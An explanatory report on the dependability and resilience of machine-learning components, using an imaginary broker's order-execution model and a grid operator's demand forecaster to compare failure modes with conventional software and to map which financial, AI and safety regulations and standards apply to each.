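# Dependability and resilience of machine-learning systems in stock markets and critical infrastructure

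## What dependability means when part of the system is learned

To build software with machine learning, engineers choose a general mathematical form, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters until the outputs fit example data. The result, called a model, runs like any other program. Brokers use such models to place orders on stock exchanges, and operators of power, water and transport networks use them to predict demand and spot equipment that is about to break down. Both industries have long experience with conventional software, whose behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote and can check against a specification. That experience applies only partly to a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data.

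Two imaginary systems illustrate the difference. In the first, a pension fund asks a broker to buy a large block of shares. Sending the whole order to the exchange at once would push the price up, so an order-execution model splits it into small orders and sets the timing, size and price of each. In the second, a grid operator, which balances electricity supply and demand across a region, uses a forecasting model to estimate demand for every hour of the next day from the weather forecast, the calendar and recent consumption. The control room uses that estimate to decide which power stations should run.

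### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary for asking whether such systems deserve trust goes back to a joint committee on terminology that specialists in fault-tolerant computing formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) refined and extended the committee's work. It keeps the original definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Dependability covers availability (the system is ready to give correct service), reliability (it keeps giving correct service), safety (it causes no catastrophe for users or surroundings), integrity (it undergoes no improper changes) and maintainability (people can repair and modify it). The paper also gives an alternative definition, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than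 is acceptable. The alternative is more useful for learned components because it allows for some failures and requires somebody to state how many are acceptable.

Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes resilience as the persistence of dependability when a system faces changes. These changes may take seconds or years, and the designers may or may not have foreseen them. An electricity demand forecaster, for example, must handle both a storm that arrives within hours and the slow spread of electric cars. In practice, a resilient system keeps its essential service going, or restores it in time, when conditions change or parts fail.

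Avižienis and colleagues explain breakdowns as a chain in which a fault (the cause) produces an error (a wrong internal state), which leads to a failure (the wrong service that users receive). A race condition, in which two parts of a program access the same stored value at the same time, illustrates this chain. Suppose the broker's conventional order system has 5,000 shares still to buy (all figures here are assumed), and two purchases of 1,000 shares complete at the same instant. Two threads, which are parts of the program running side by side, each read 5,000, subtract 1,000 and write back 4,000, although the correct count is 3,000.

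The fault is a missing lock, a few instructions that would make the second thread wait for the first. It may have been dormant for years, because purchases rarely complete at exactly the same time. The error is the wrong count. The failure comes later, when the system buys 4,000 more shares instead of 3,000, leaving the pension fund with 1,000 shares it never ordered. If the fund cancels the rest of the order before then, the error does no harm. The chain can continue past the broker, because the surplus shares are a fault from the point of view of the fund's own risk system.

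This sort of failure is systematic, meaning it has a definite cause that only a change to the design or the documentation can remove. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a race condition to show how software differs from hardware, whose components wear out and break at random, at rates engineers can measure. An engineer can remove the race condition by adding a lock, and then test the fix by running the operations at the same time.

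### The same chain with a learned component

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies the chain to learned models. Limits in the training data or model architecture leave an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose it, and the model gives a wrong output. If the checks after the model do not compensate, the whole system acts unsafely.

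Suppose the grid operator's forecaster was fitted to five years of records that contain no public holiday during a severe heatwave. On the first such day, offices are empty while air conditioners run in every home. The forecaster predicts a peak of 30 gigawatts, but demand reaches 33 (again, assumed figures). The gap in the records is the fault, which stays dormant until the hot holiday activates it, and the low forecast is the error. The error leads to a failure only if there is too little reserve generation to cover the difference, in which case the control room may have to disconnect some customers.

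So the chain carries over, but it fits less well in three places. One is the search for the fault. An engineer can point to the instructions where the lock should be, but nobody can do this with the forecaster, because its behaviour on hot holidays is spread over all its parameters. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, concludes that large models are so hard to understand that nobody can inspect their internals for errors and gaps in coverage.

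Researchers do not even agree on where the fault lies. Burton puts it in the training data or the architecture. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) counts operating conditions as the fault when they differ from those considered in training, along with inputs that an attacker has crafted to mislead the model. Both views fit the 2004 taxonomy, in which an external fault can only do harm where an internal weakness already exists. The taxonomy also defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so somebody has to judge which cause to call the fault, and that judgement affects the remedy. The grid operator should obtain or simulate records of hot holidays if the fault lies in the data, but if it lies in the conditions, the better course is to narrow the operating range (the stated conditions under which the operator may rely on the component) and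 have a person make the forecast on such days.

A learned component is also harder to specify. The order counter's complete specification is that the count equals the shares ordered minus the shares bought. Burton observes that in machine learning the training data replace a detailed specification of the required behaviour, and that listing the correct output for every input is infeasible for all but trivial applications. No document gives the right demand forecast for a hot holiday, so developers rely on records of past days and hope they cover enough cases. Conventional specifications can have faults too, which Avižienis and colleagues call specification faults, but a reviewer can at least read the specification and object to it. It is much harder to review five years of demand records for what is missing from them.

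The broker is in a worse position than the grid operator, who can compare the forecast with actual demand once the day is over. The broker can see what prices the model obtained, but not what prices a different sequence of orders would have obtained, because the market reacts to the orders themselves. *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2023) notes that finance in general usually has only one history to learn from, with no view of what might have happened otherwise.

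A learned model can also produce wrong outputs when nothing is broken. Training minimises a measure of error but rarely brings it to zero, and a model with no error on its training data may still err on new data. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems in safety engineering may need failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure is a share of images and the second is a rate for a whole subsystem, but the gap is so large that the comparison is still useful. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close that gap by statistical learning alone.

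One bad output is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault in a learned component than in conventional software. A single wrong share count shows that an order system contains a fault, but a forecasting model can miss by 2 percent and still be good, as can an execution model that buys at above the day's average price on many orders. The requirement has to specify how often the output may be wrong, by how much, and how many times in a row.

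This way of thinking also gives people an excuse when errors cause harm. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) observes that many experts would call misclassification and statistical error features of machine learning, whereas a programmer would once have called them bugs. It warns that presenting such errors as inevitable can make it harder to assign blame for the harm they cause. The warning is fair, because although a forecaster will inevitably be wrong sometimes, people decide whether to set a limit on the error or hold reserve against it.

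*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, argues that existing methods for analysing failures apply unchanged to machine learning. It accepts that machine learning introduces its own kinds of fault, such as faults in the training set or the network's structure, but argues that these only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and that most conventional software also fails by giving an incorrect output for some input. The argument holds at the boundary of the component, where a limit on order size stops an absurd order whether a race condition or a neural network produced it. However, much of the practical trouble with learned components lies in detecting that an output is bad and tracing it to a cause, and the argument does not help with either.

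### New inputs, changing data, missing alarms

In daily operation the strains show up as three differences from conventional software.

A learned component's behaviour on new inputs is hard to predict. The National Academies committee says that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that "coverage" is hard to define when each input consists of very many numbers. Existing methods also struggle to tell whether a given new input is covered. In one of the committee's examples, a drone-racing controller trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after the organisers changed the track a little. A change that seems small to people can be large for a model. With a written rule such as "reject any order above 10,000 shares", by contrast, a reader can work out the result for an order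 of any size, including sizes that nobody has ever sent.

A learned component can get worse when the data change, even if nobody modifies it. Cohen and colleagues describe an option-pricing model whose data come only from a calm period or from an earlier set of regulations, and point out that training data become an integral part of a data-driven model. An execution model fitted to a calm market still reflects calm conditions when the market becomes volatile. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift, and its several forms need different remedies.

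A system may also fail silently, meaning that it keeps running and returns plausible but wrong outputs with no error message. A demand forecast of 30 gigawatts, for example, looks the same whether it is right or wrong. (In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and use "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts an AI service as failing both when users cannot reach it and when it answers wrongly. Ordinary monitoring is good at detecting that a service is unreachable, but a wrong answer may be discovered only when the true outcome is known, which is a day later for the forecaster and perhaps never for the broker.

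### What conventional software shares

The race condition described above shows that conventional software can also fail silently and in ways that are hard to predict. The broker received no message that the count was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues report that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". These faults become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers may be unable to reproduce them. Khlaaf similarly observes that growing scale and complexity have led software systems to behave in seemingly non-deterministic ways.

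Conventional software can also change when nobody edits it. Administrators set parameters wrongly, which the 2004 taxonomy treats as a broad class of fault. Long-running programs accumulate leaked memory and rounding errors. Bought-in components come with unknown faults and specifications that may be incomplete or incorrect. Problems with historical data are also older than machine learning. Cohen and colleagues say that these data risks are not unique to machine learning, but matter more there because learned models depend on the data more than hand-built ones do.

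The remaining difference is mostly in what engineers can check. The broker can catch the wrong share count at once by subtracting the confirmed purchases from the order and comparing the exact result with the counter. The grid operator has no such calculation today for tomorrow's demand. Comparing the forecast with last week's figures or with a second model is worthwhile, but on a hot public holiday last week's figures are wrong too, and a second model fitted to the same records may well have the same gap. The repairs also differ. The lock fixes the counter without changing the rest of the program, whereas refitting the forecaster with new records can change its output for every day of the year.

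### Where learned components act today

How much a learned component's dependability matters depends on how directly the component acts. Some components give advice that a person may ignore. Others produce forecasts that a person or another program uses to make a decision. Still others control something directly, which may leave no time for anyone to object.

All these arrangements exist in finance. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl list the tasks to which investment firms can apply machine learning in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, a legal study from about 2022. Analysing the mood of social media posts or the text of financial reports is advice, generating a trading signal is a forecast, and executing trades, as in the broker's case, is direct control. They report that the most sophisticated firms already made substantial use of machine learning in trading, and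 they describe artificial trading agents as a subject of research. The study is a few years old and does not count users, so it is better evidence of what firms use machine learning for than of how widely they use it.

For infrastructure, the most useful guide is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The guide groups uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that arranges industrial equipment in levels, from the machinery up to office systems.

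| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate a process automatically | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
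| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Workflow improvement; analysis of plant and office data for threats and performance |

CISA presents these as established and potential uses, so the table is not a count of deployed systems either. The examples at levels 2 and 3 are mostly advice and prediction. Direct control appears at level 1, in small models with narrow tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically belong at levels 4 and 5, and CISA says they almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

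The demand forecaster, which falls in the middle group, officially only informs the control room. But if the staff have accepted its figure every day for two years, or if a scheduling program reads the figure automatically, its forecasts in effect determine which power stations run. A component is properly called advisory only while somebody has the time, the knowledge and another source of information they need to disagree with it.

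CISA also recommends asking whether an established method already meets the need before adding a learned one. Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison by Ruf and Wang (2021) of methods for hedging options, which means offsetting the risk of holding them. On data not used to train the models, a simple fixed adjustment to a textbook formula outperformed 14 of 16 models, including every supervised neural network, when the hedge was updated daily. The test covered a single period and ignored transaction costs, so the result may not hold on a real trading desk. But a simple rule that performs nearly as well as a learned model can also serve as a backup if the model fails.

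### Stopping and carrying on

The broker and the grid operator differ most in what they can do once they suspect the model. The broker can usually stop it. A kill switch cancels the open orders and blocks new ones at once, and a human trader can finish the job by hand. Stopping can lose money, since the pension fund may hold only half the shares it wanted as the price rises, and an interrupted hedge can leave a firm exposed. But the broker can estimate the loss, and the model can no longer add to it by sending more orders. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and this is a reasonable goal for an order-execution model.

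For the grid, a halt is the failure that operators are trying to avoid. Laprie places energy and water supply among the classical infrastructures with an availability of at least "five nines", or 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes and fifteen seconds of outage a year. Availability and safety can conflict, according to the taxonomy, so designers must trade one for the other. The choice is fairly easy for the broker, because stopping for an afternoon protects it against runaway losses. The grid operator cannot make the system safe by shutting it down, because a blackout is itself a danger to hospitals, water pumps and anyone in a lift.

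The grid operator can, however, switch off the forecaster, as long as the electricity supply continues and the operator still has some estimate of tomorrow's demand. CISA asks for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation. For the forecaster, this fallback might be a rule that takes demand at the same hour last week and corrects it for temperature. The rule will be less accurate than the model on most days. If the operator has run both side by side for a year, the control room knows roughly how much less accurate the rule is and can hold extra reserve to cover the difference. If nobody has run the rule since the model was introduced, the operator has a second untested component and a few hours to find out whether it works.

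## Which rules and standards apply

No single rulebook covers machine-learning components. Most of the relevant texts regulate a type of organisation or activity, and many of their drafters did not have machine learning in mind. Which rules apply to a system therefore depends first on who operates it (an investment firm, a bank, a stock exchange, a power company), and then on what the component does and in which country. For example, a model that sets the price of an order falls under rules that don't cover a model that only suggests a purchase to a trader.

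How binding a text is matters as much as what it covers. Laws and the technical standards that regulators adopt under them are binding, and a firm that breaks them risks a fine or the loss of its licence. A supervisory expectation explains how a regulator interprets the law and what its inspectors will look for. A firm may take a different approach, but it should be ready to explain why. Voluntary guidance and industry standards are not binding by themselves, though a contract, a licence condition or a court's view of good practice can give them legal force. A single document can contain binding rules, supervisory expectations and voluntary provisions.

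### Trading in the European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. Article 17 requires firms that trade this way to have effective systems and risk controls. A technical standard, RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements for governance, testing, order limits and a yearly self-assessment. Both are binding, but MiFID II is a directive, which each member state writes into its own law, while RTS 6 is a regulation and applies directly.

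The broker's execution model is covered because it sets the timing, size and price of each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), gives the slicing of large orders into smaller ones as an example. The model would still be covered if the broker called it advisory and had a trader approve every order, because an algorithm would still have determined the order's parameters. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided the execution is not algorithmic either.

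ESMA holds an investment firm "fully and solely responsible" for algorithms it procures or outsources, even if the supplier is outside the EU and not authorised in the EU. If a client such as a pension fund sends its own orders through a broker's connection to the exchange, the broker must ensure that those orders also comply with the rules.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA relies on more general articles. Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a yearly self-assessment, and ESMA only wants national regulators to check whether firms consider their use of AI in it. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This goes well beyond the article, because a compliance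 officer can understand that a model learned from past orders to reduce trading costs without knowing why it sent a particular order.

The briefing is non-binding, and it does not even operate on the "comply or explain" basis that ESMA uses for some other guidance. But ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in authorisations and on-site inspections, so a regulator is likely to raise the matter with a broker that ignores it. The safest way to read the briefing is to check which legal article, if any, supports each sentence. For example, RTS 6 obliges firms to have a mechanism that blocks orders outside set limits, so a broker without one is breaking the law. ESMA strongly recommends an earlier warning that alerts the trader as an order approaches a limit, but the law does not require it, and a broker without it may only face difficult questions at an inspection.

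The UK kept its own versions of these rules when it left the EU. ESMA's briefing has no formal status in the UK, but Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* advises UK firms to consider it by analogy because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own review of algorithmic trading controls in August 2025.

### Trading in the United States

The closest American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. This legally binding rule covers broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, or that give customers such access. They must maintain risk controls on the orders that pass through, keep those controls under their own direct and exclusive control (with narrow exceptions), and have the chief executive certify compliance every year. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight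 Capital, which paid $12 million after faulty conventional software sent a large number of unintended orders to the market.

Rule 15c3-5 requires the same checks for an order that a trader types by hand as for one from a neural network. In the EU, a firm that trades only by hand is outside RTS 6 unless it provides clients with direct electronic access. ESMA still expects such a firm to have some means of stopping erroneous orders under MiFID II's general organisational requirements. The American approach avoids arguments about what counts as an algorithm, but the rule contains no guidance on how to test a learned component.

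Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, comes much closer to the vocabulary of dependability. It requires written policies reasonably designed to give systems adequate capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability and security, and it requires operators to report disruptions to the SEC. But it applies to the market's own institutions, such as exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems, and not to ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed in 2023 to add the largest broker-dealers but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The regulation therefore covers an exchange's matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, but not the model that sends orders to it. It would also cover a learned component inside the exchange's own trading or surveillance systems.

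### When the broker belongs to a bank

Banks also have guidance on model risk, meaning the losses that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a single document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers 2026-13 in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

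The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards and states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than 30 billion dollars in total assets, and to smaller ones only if they have unusual exposure to models.

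A "model", for this purpose, is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based software without such theories behind it, so the broker's order counter, with its race condition, is not a model, although it can lose as much money as one. The learned part of the execution system, which estimates how far each purchase will move the price, seems to fit the definition well.

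Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps traditional statistical models and other AI models in scope. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks with little supervision. An execution model that fits a curve to past trades is surely not generative, but it might count as agentic because it sends orders without human approval.

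The OCC has since addressed part of what the agencies left out. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", a term from an October executive order that covers what used to be called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems and includes market activities among their uses. It suggests that examiners classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In one of its examples, a "simple rules-based agent" with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The broker's execution model can also be an agent if a rules-based program can be one.

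A bank could therefore argue that its execution model falls under the April guidance, the November framework, or partly under each. The choice makes little legal difference. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and that the OCC does not intend it as a required self-assessment for banks. In practice, the choice affects which questions an examiner is likely to ask.

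### Infrastructure and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the only binding text here that specifically regulates AI. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

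Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators set a fixed date instead of tying it to the publication of standards, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

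The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's new recital, a system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, offer the best available indication of how the demand forecaster would be classified. The Commission stresses that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft sets three conditions, all of which must hold. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must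 be used in the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation deploying it must be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive. The same software used by a smaller utility without that status is out of scope.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft's examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that matches the forecaster, a system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, "where core safety functions are handled separately". A system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk. Two models in the same control room, perhaps fitted to the same records, can therefore be classified differently.

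It makes sense to draw the line there, because almost anything in a power company can contribute to a blackout, and a category that included every such system would be useless. But a system's intended purpose is a poor guide to its effects. The forecaster is not intended to protect the public, yet a low forecast can still lead to disconnections. The condition about separate safety functions therefore deserves more attention than it may get. If the operator sets its reserve generation as a percentage of the same forecast, the reserve will be too small whenever the forecast is too low. An operator that relies on the exclusion should be able to show which protections would still work if the forecast were badly wrong.

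Under the transitional rule, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private operator with a clearly high-risk system therefore has an incentive to install it in November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, which is bad for a learned component because its data will keep changing.

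### The asymmetry with trading

No such date applies to the broker because, according to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. A trading system that interacts directly with people could still have to inform them that they are dealing with AI, but an execution model interacts only with an exchange.

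Under the EU AI Act, an AI pressure sensor in a waterworks can be high-risk, while a model that trades billions of euros is not. Some financial uses are high-risk too. Legal 500 lists creditworthiness assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance among the Annex III uses, but those are decisions about a named person who may be refused something. The Act's categories do not capture harm from a disorderly market well, because it is spread over a great many people, most of whom never learn which model was responsible.

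European law still regulates trading models through RTS 6, which already requires the broker to test its algorithm, limit its orders and review the whole arrangement every year. The AI Act would require nothing comparable of a forecaster that falls outside the high-risk category. The broker therefore has more specific binding duties than the forecaster in these two examples, although the AI Act on its own seems stricter on infrastructure.

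### Safety standards for equipment

Engineers who build protective equipment for power stations or chemical plants usually work to IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a relay that disconnects an overheating transformer performs a safety function. The standard is voluntary, but contracts often require it and regulators commonly treat it as a benchmark of good practice.

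IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that operates continuously or that the plant calls on often, the levels correspond to these rates of dangerous failure:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
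| SIL 3 | from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware. Software failures are systematic, so the standard instead prescribes methods for specifying, designing and testing software, which become stricter at each higher level. These methods depend on a written specification and code that engineers can trace back to it, and a neural network has neither. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and it recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards.

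ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that they can handle only with additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It also sorts uses of AI by how directly the AI affects the safety function. The most demanding category is AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety function. Near the other end is AI that has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making the protective equipment act more often.

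The forecaster belongs in that last category, because a low forecast can force automatic protection to act. This description is more useful than the one in the draft EU guidelines, because it covers the forecast's influence and not only whether anyone intended a safety purpose. But a technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a system against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

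### What grid and nuclear regulators ask for

The grid operator's most concrete duties come from electricity regulation. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. One of these, TOP-002, requires the organisation that balances supply and demand to have an operating plan for the next day that addresses expected demand patterns and reserve requirements. The standard does not prescribe a forecasting method, so the operator may use a neural network, a spreadsheet or an experienced engineer's judgement. The operator is responsible for the plan whichever method it uses.

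Regulators have otherwise addressed AI mainly through advice. Ofgem, which regulates energy in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025 that sets out good practice without adding obligations. In a joint paper in September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, the United States and Canada asked developers to consider how serious the consequences of an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. They also asked developers to build on established nuclear safety engineering rather than wait for AI-specific nuclear standards, which are likely to lag behind the technology.

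The CISA-led principles of December 2025 are also advice, even though government agencies wrote them, so an operator can ignore them without breaking the law. But they are the most specific text available for the forecaster, and an insurer, a customer or an accident investigator may ask an operator why it did not follow them.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Most of the binding rules above are technology-neutral: they impose the same duties whatever technique a firm uses. The UK authorities have defended this approach for years. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA told the government that their existing frameworks already addressed many of the risks of AI, and in 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI. The argument for this approach is that customers and markets suffer the same harm whether a formula or a neural network caused it, and that a rule about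 a particular technique will soon be out of date.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's January 2026 report on AI in financial services accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked for fairly moderate remedies. It wanted stress tests built around AI, and FCA guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and who within a firm is accountable. By asking for guidance on the existing rules, the committee accepted that they can stay. It disagrees with the three bodies over whether firms can work out for themselves what those rules require of a machine-learning component.

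American bankers have had a similar argument about SR 26-2. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out agentic AI on their own. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies, in effect, that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework and that banks still have a duty to govern it. Both are opinion pieces, and they are compatible, because a bank can have a duty without knowing how to fulfil it. With its later framework, the OCC tries to help without writing new rules. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, in the National Law Review, describes the framework as technology-neutral supervision because it tells examiners to include AI in existing risk categories.

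Supervisors already ask banks AI-specific questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), an October report based on unnamed sources, says US regulators are asking banks how they limit autonomous systems, audit their decisions and shut them down. It also says the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, concerned that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had feared, are pressing banks for better recovery plans.

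Neutral rules such as Rule 15c3-5 work well at the boundary of the component. They work less well where they assume a specification to test against or a clear moment at which behaviour changed, since a learned component may have neither. ESMA had to stretch an article about compliance staff's general understanding to cover explainable algorithms, and even then could only recommend explainability. This is good evidence for the Committee's complaint, but weaker evidence for a separate AI law. The AI Act is such a law, and its infrastructure duties have so far been postponed and will probably not cover the forecaster when they take effect.

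### The two examples against the rules

The table shows which rules and standards apply in December 2026, assuming that the broker trades in both the EU and the United States and that the grid operator may be in either.

| Text | Force | Broker's execution model | Grid operator's forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 17, and RTS 6 | Law (EU) | Covered, even if a trader approves each order | Not covered |
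| ESMA's briefing | Non-binding supervisory guidance | Shapes what national regulators look for | Not covered |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Law (US) | Orders covered, however the broker produces them | Not covered |
| Regulation SCI | Law (US) | Not covered, unless the broker also runs a large trading venue | Not covered |
| SR 26-2 | Unenforceable guidance (US) | Relevant if the broker belongs to a large bank and the model is not agentic | Not covered |
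| OCC framework of November 2026 | Guidance for examiners (US) | Relevant if a national bank runs the model and examiners regard it as agentic | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law (EU), from 2 December 2027 | Not covered at present | Probably not covered, if core safety functions are separate |
| NERC standard TOP-002 | Law (US) | Not covered | Next-day plan required, by whatever forecasting method |
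| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | Not designed for trading | Relevant to protective equipment, not to the forecast itself |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | Not designed for trading | Useful for describing its indirect effect on safety |
| CISA-led principles | Voluntary guidance | Not designed for trading | Relevant where the forecast feeds operational technology |

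## Turning possible harms into testable requirements

None of these rules specifies how large the errors in a demand forecast may be, or how often they may occur. The grid operator has to work out those limits. It first names the harm, then traces how a model's output could lead to it, counts the other barriers that could prevent it, and only then derives what the model must achieve. A team that starts from the model is likely to write down a figure the model already reaches, such as 97 percent accuracy, without knowing whether that is enough.

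### From a harm to its causes

For the grid operator, the harm is having to disconnect customers because there is too little generation. For the broker, it is losing money on orders nobody wanted, or disturbing the price for everyone else in the market. An inaccurate forecast is harmful only if it leads to outcomes like these.

The operator also has to state how much of the harm it will accept. The National Academies committee treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and says that engineers, companies, regulators and the public need to settle the tolerable level through dialogue. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests basing the figure on the record of an existing system, existing standards, or the views of experts and users. If the operator's old forecasting method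 contributed to one shortage in ten years and the public tolerated it, that rate is a defensible starting point.

Hazard analysis looks for ways a system could cause such harms. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes its five steps. Analysts list the losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls what, identify control actions that could be unsafe, ask why each might happen, and derive constraints to prevent those actions.

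In the broker's case the main control action is sending an order. The model might send one after the client has cancelled, fail to send one that would complete a hedge, send one too late, or keep buying after it has bought enough. It could buy too much because confirmations from the exchange arrive slowly and the quantity still to buy looks larger than it is, even though the model and the exchange are both working as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) cites this kind of unsafe interaction between correctly functioning components as the reason for using STPA. It also notes that analysts can write the resulting requirements in testable form. Here the requirement might be that the system sends no new orders while confirmations are more than half a second late, which a tester can check by delaying them.

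*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls the method labour-intensive and says that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. The method also produces no numbers, so engineers often use a fault tree when they need them.

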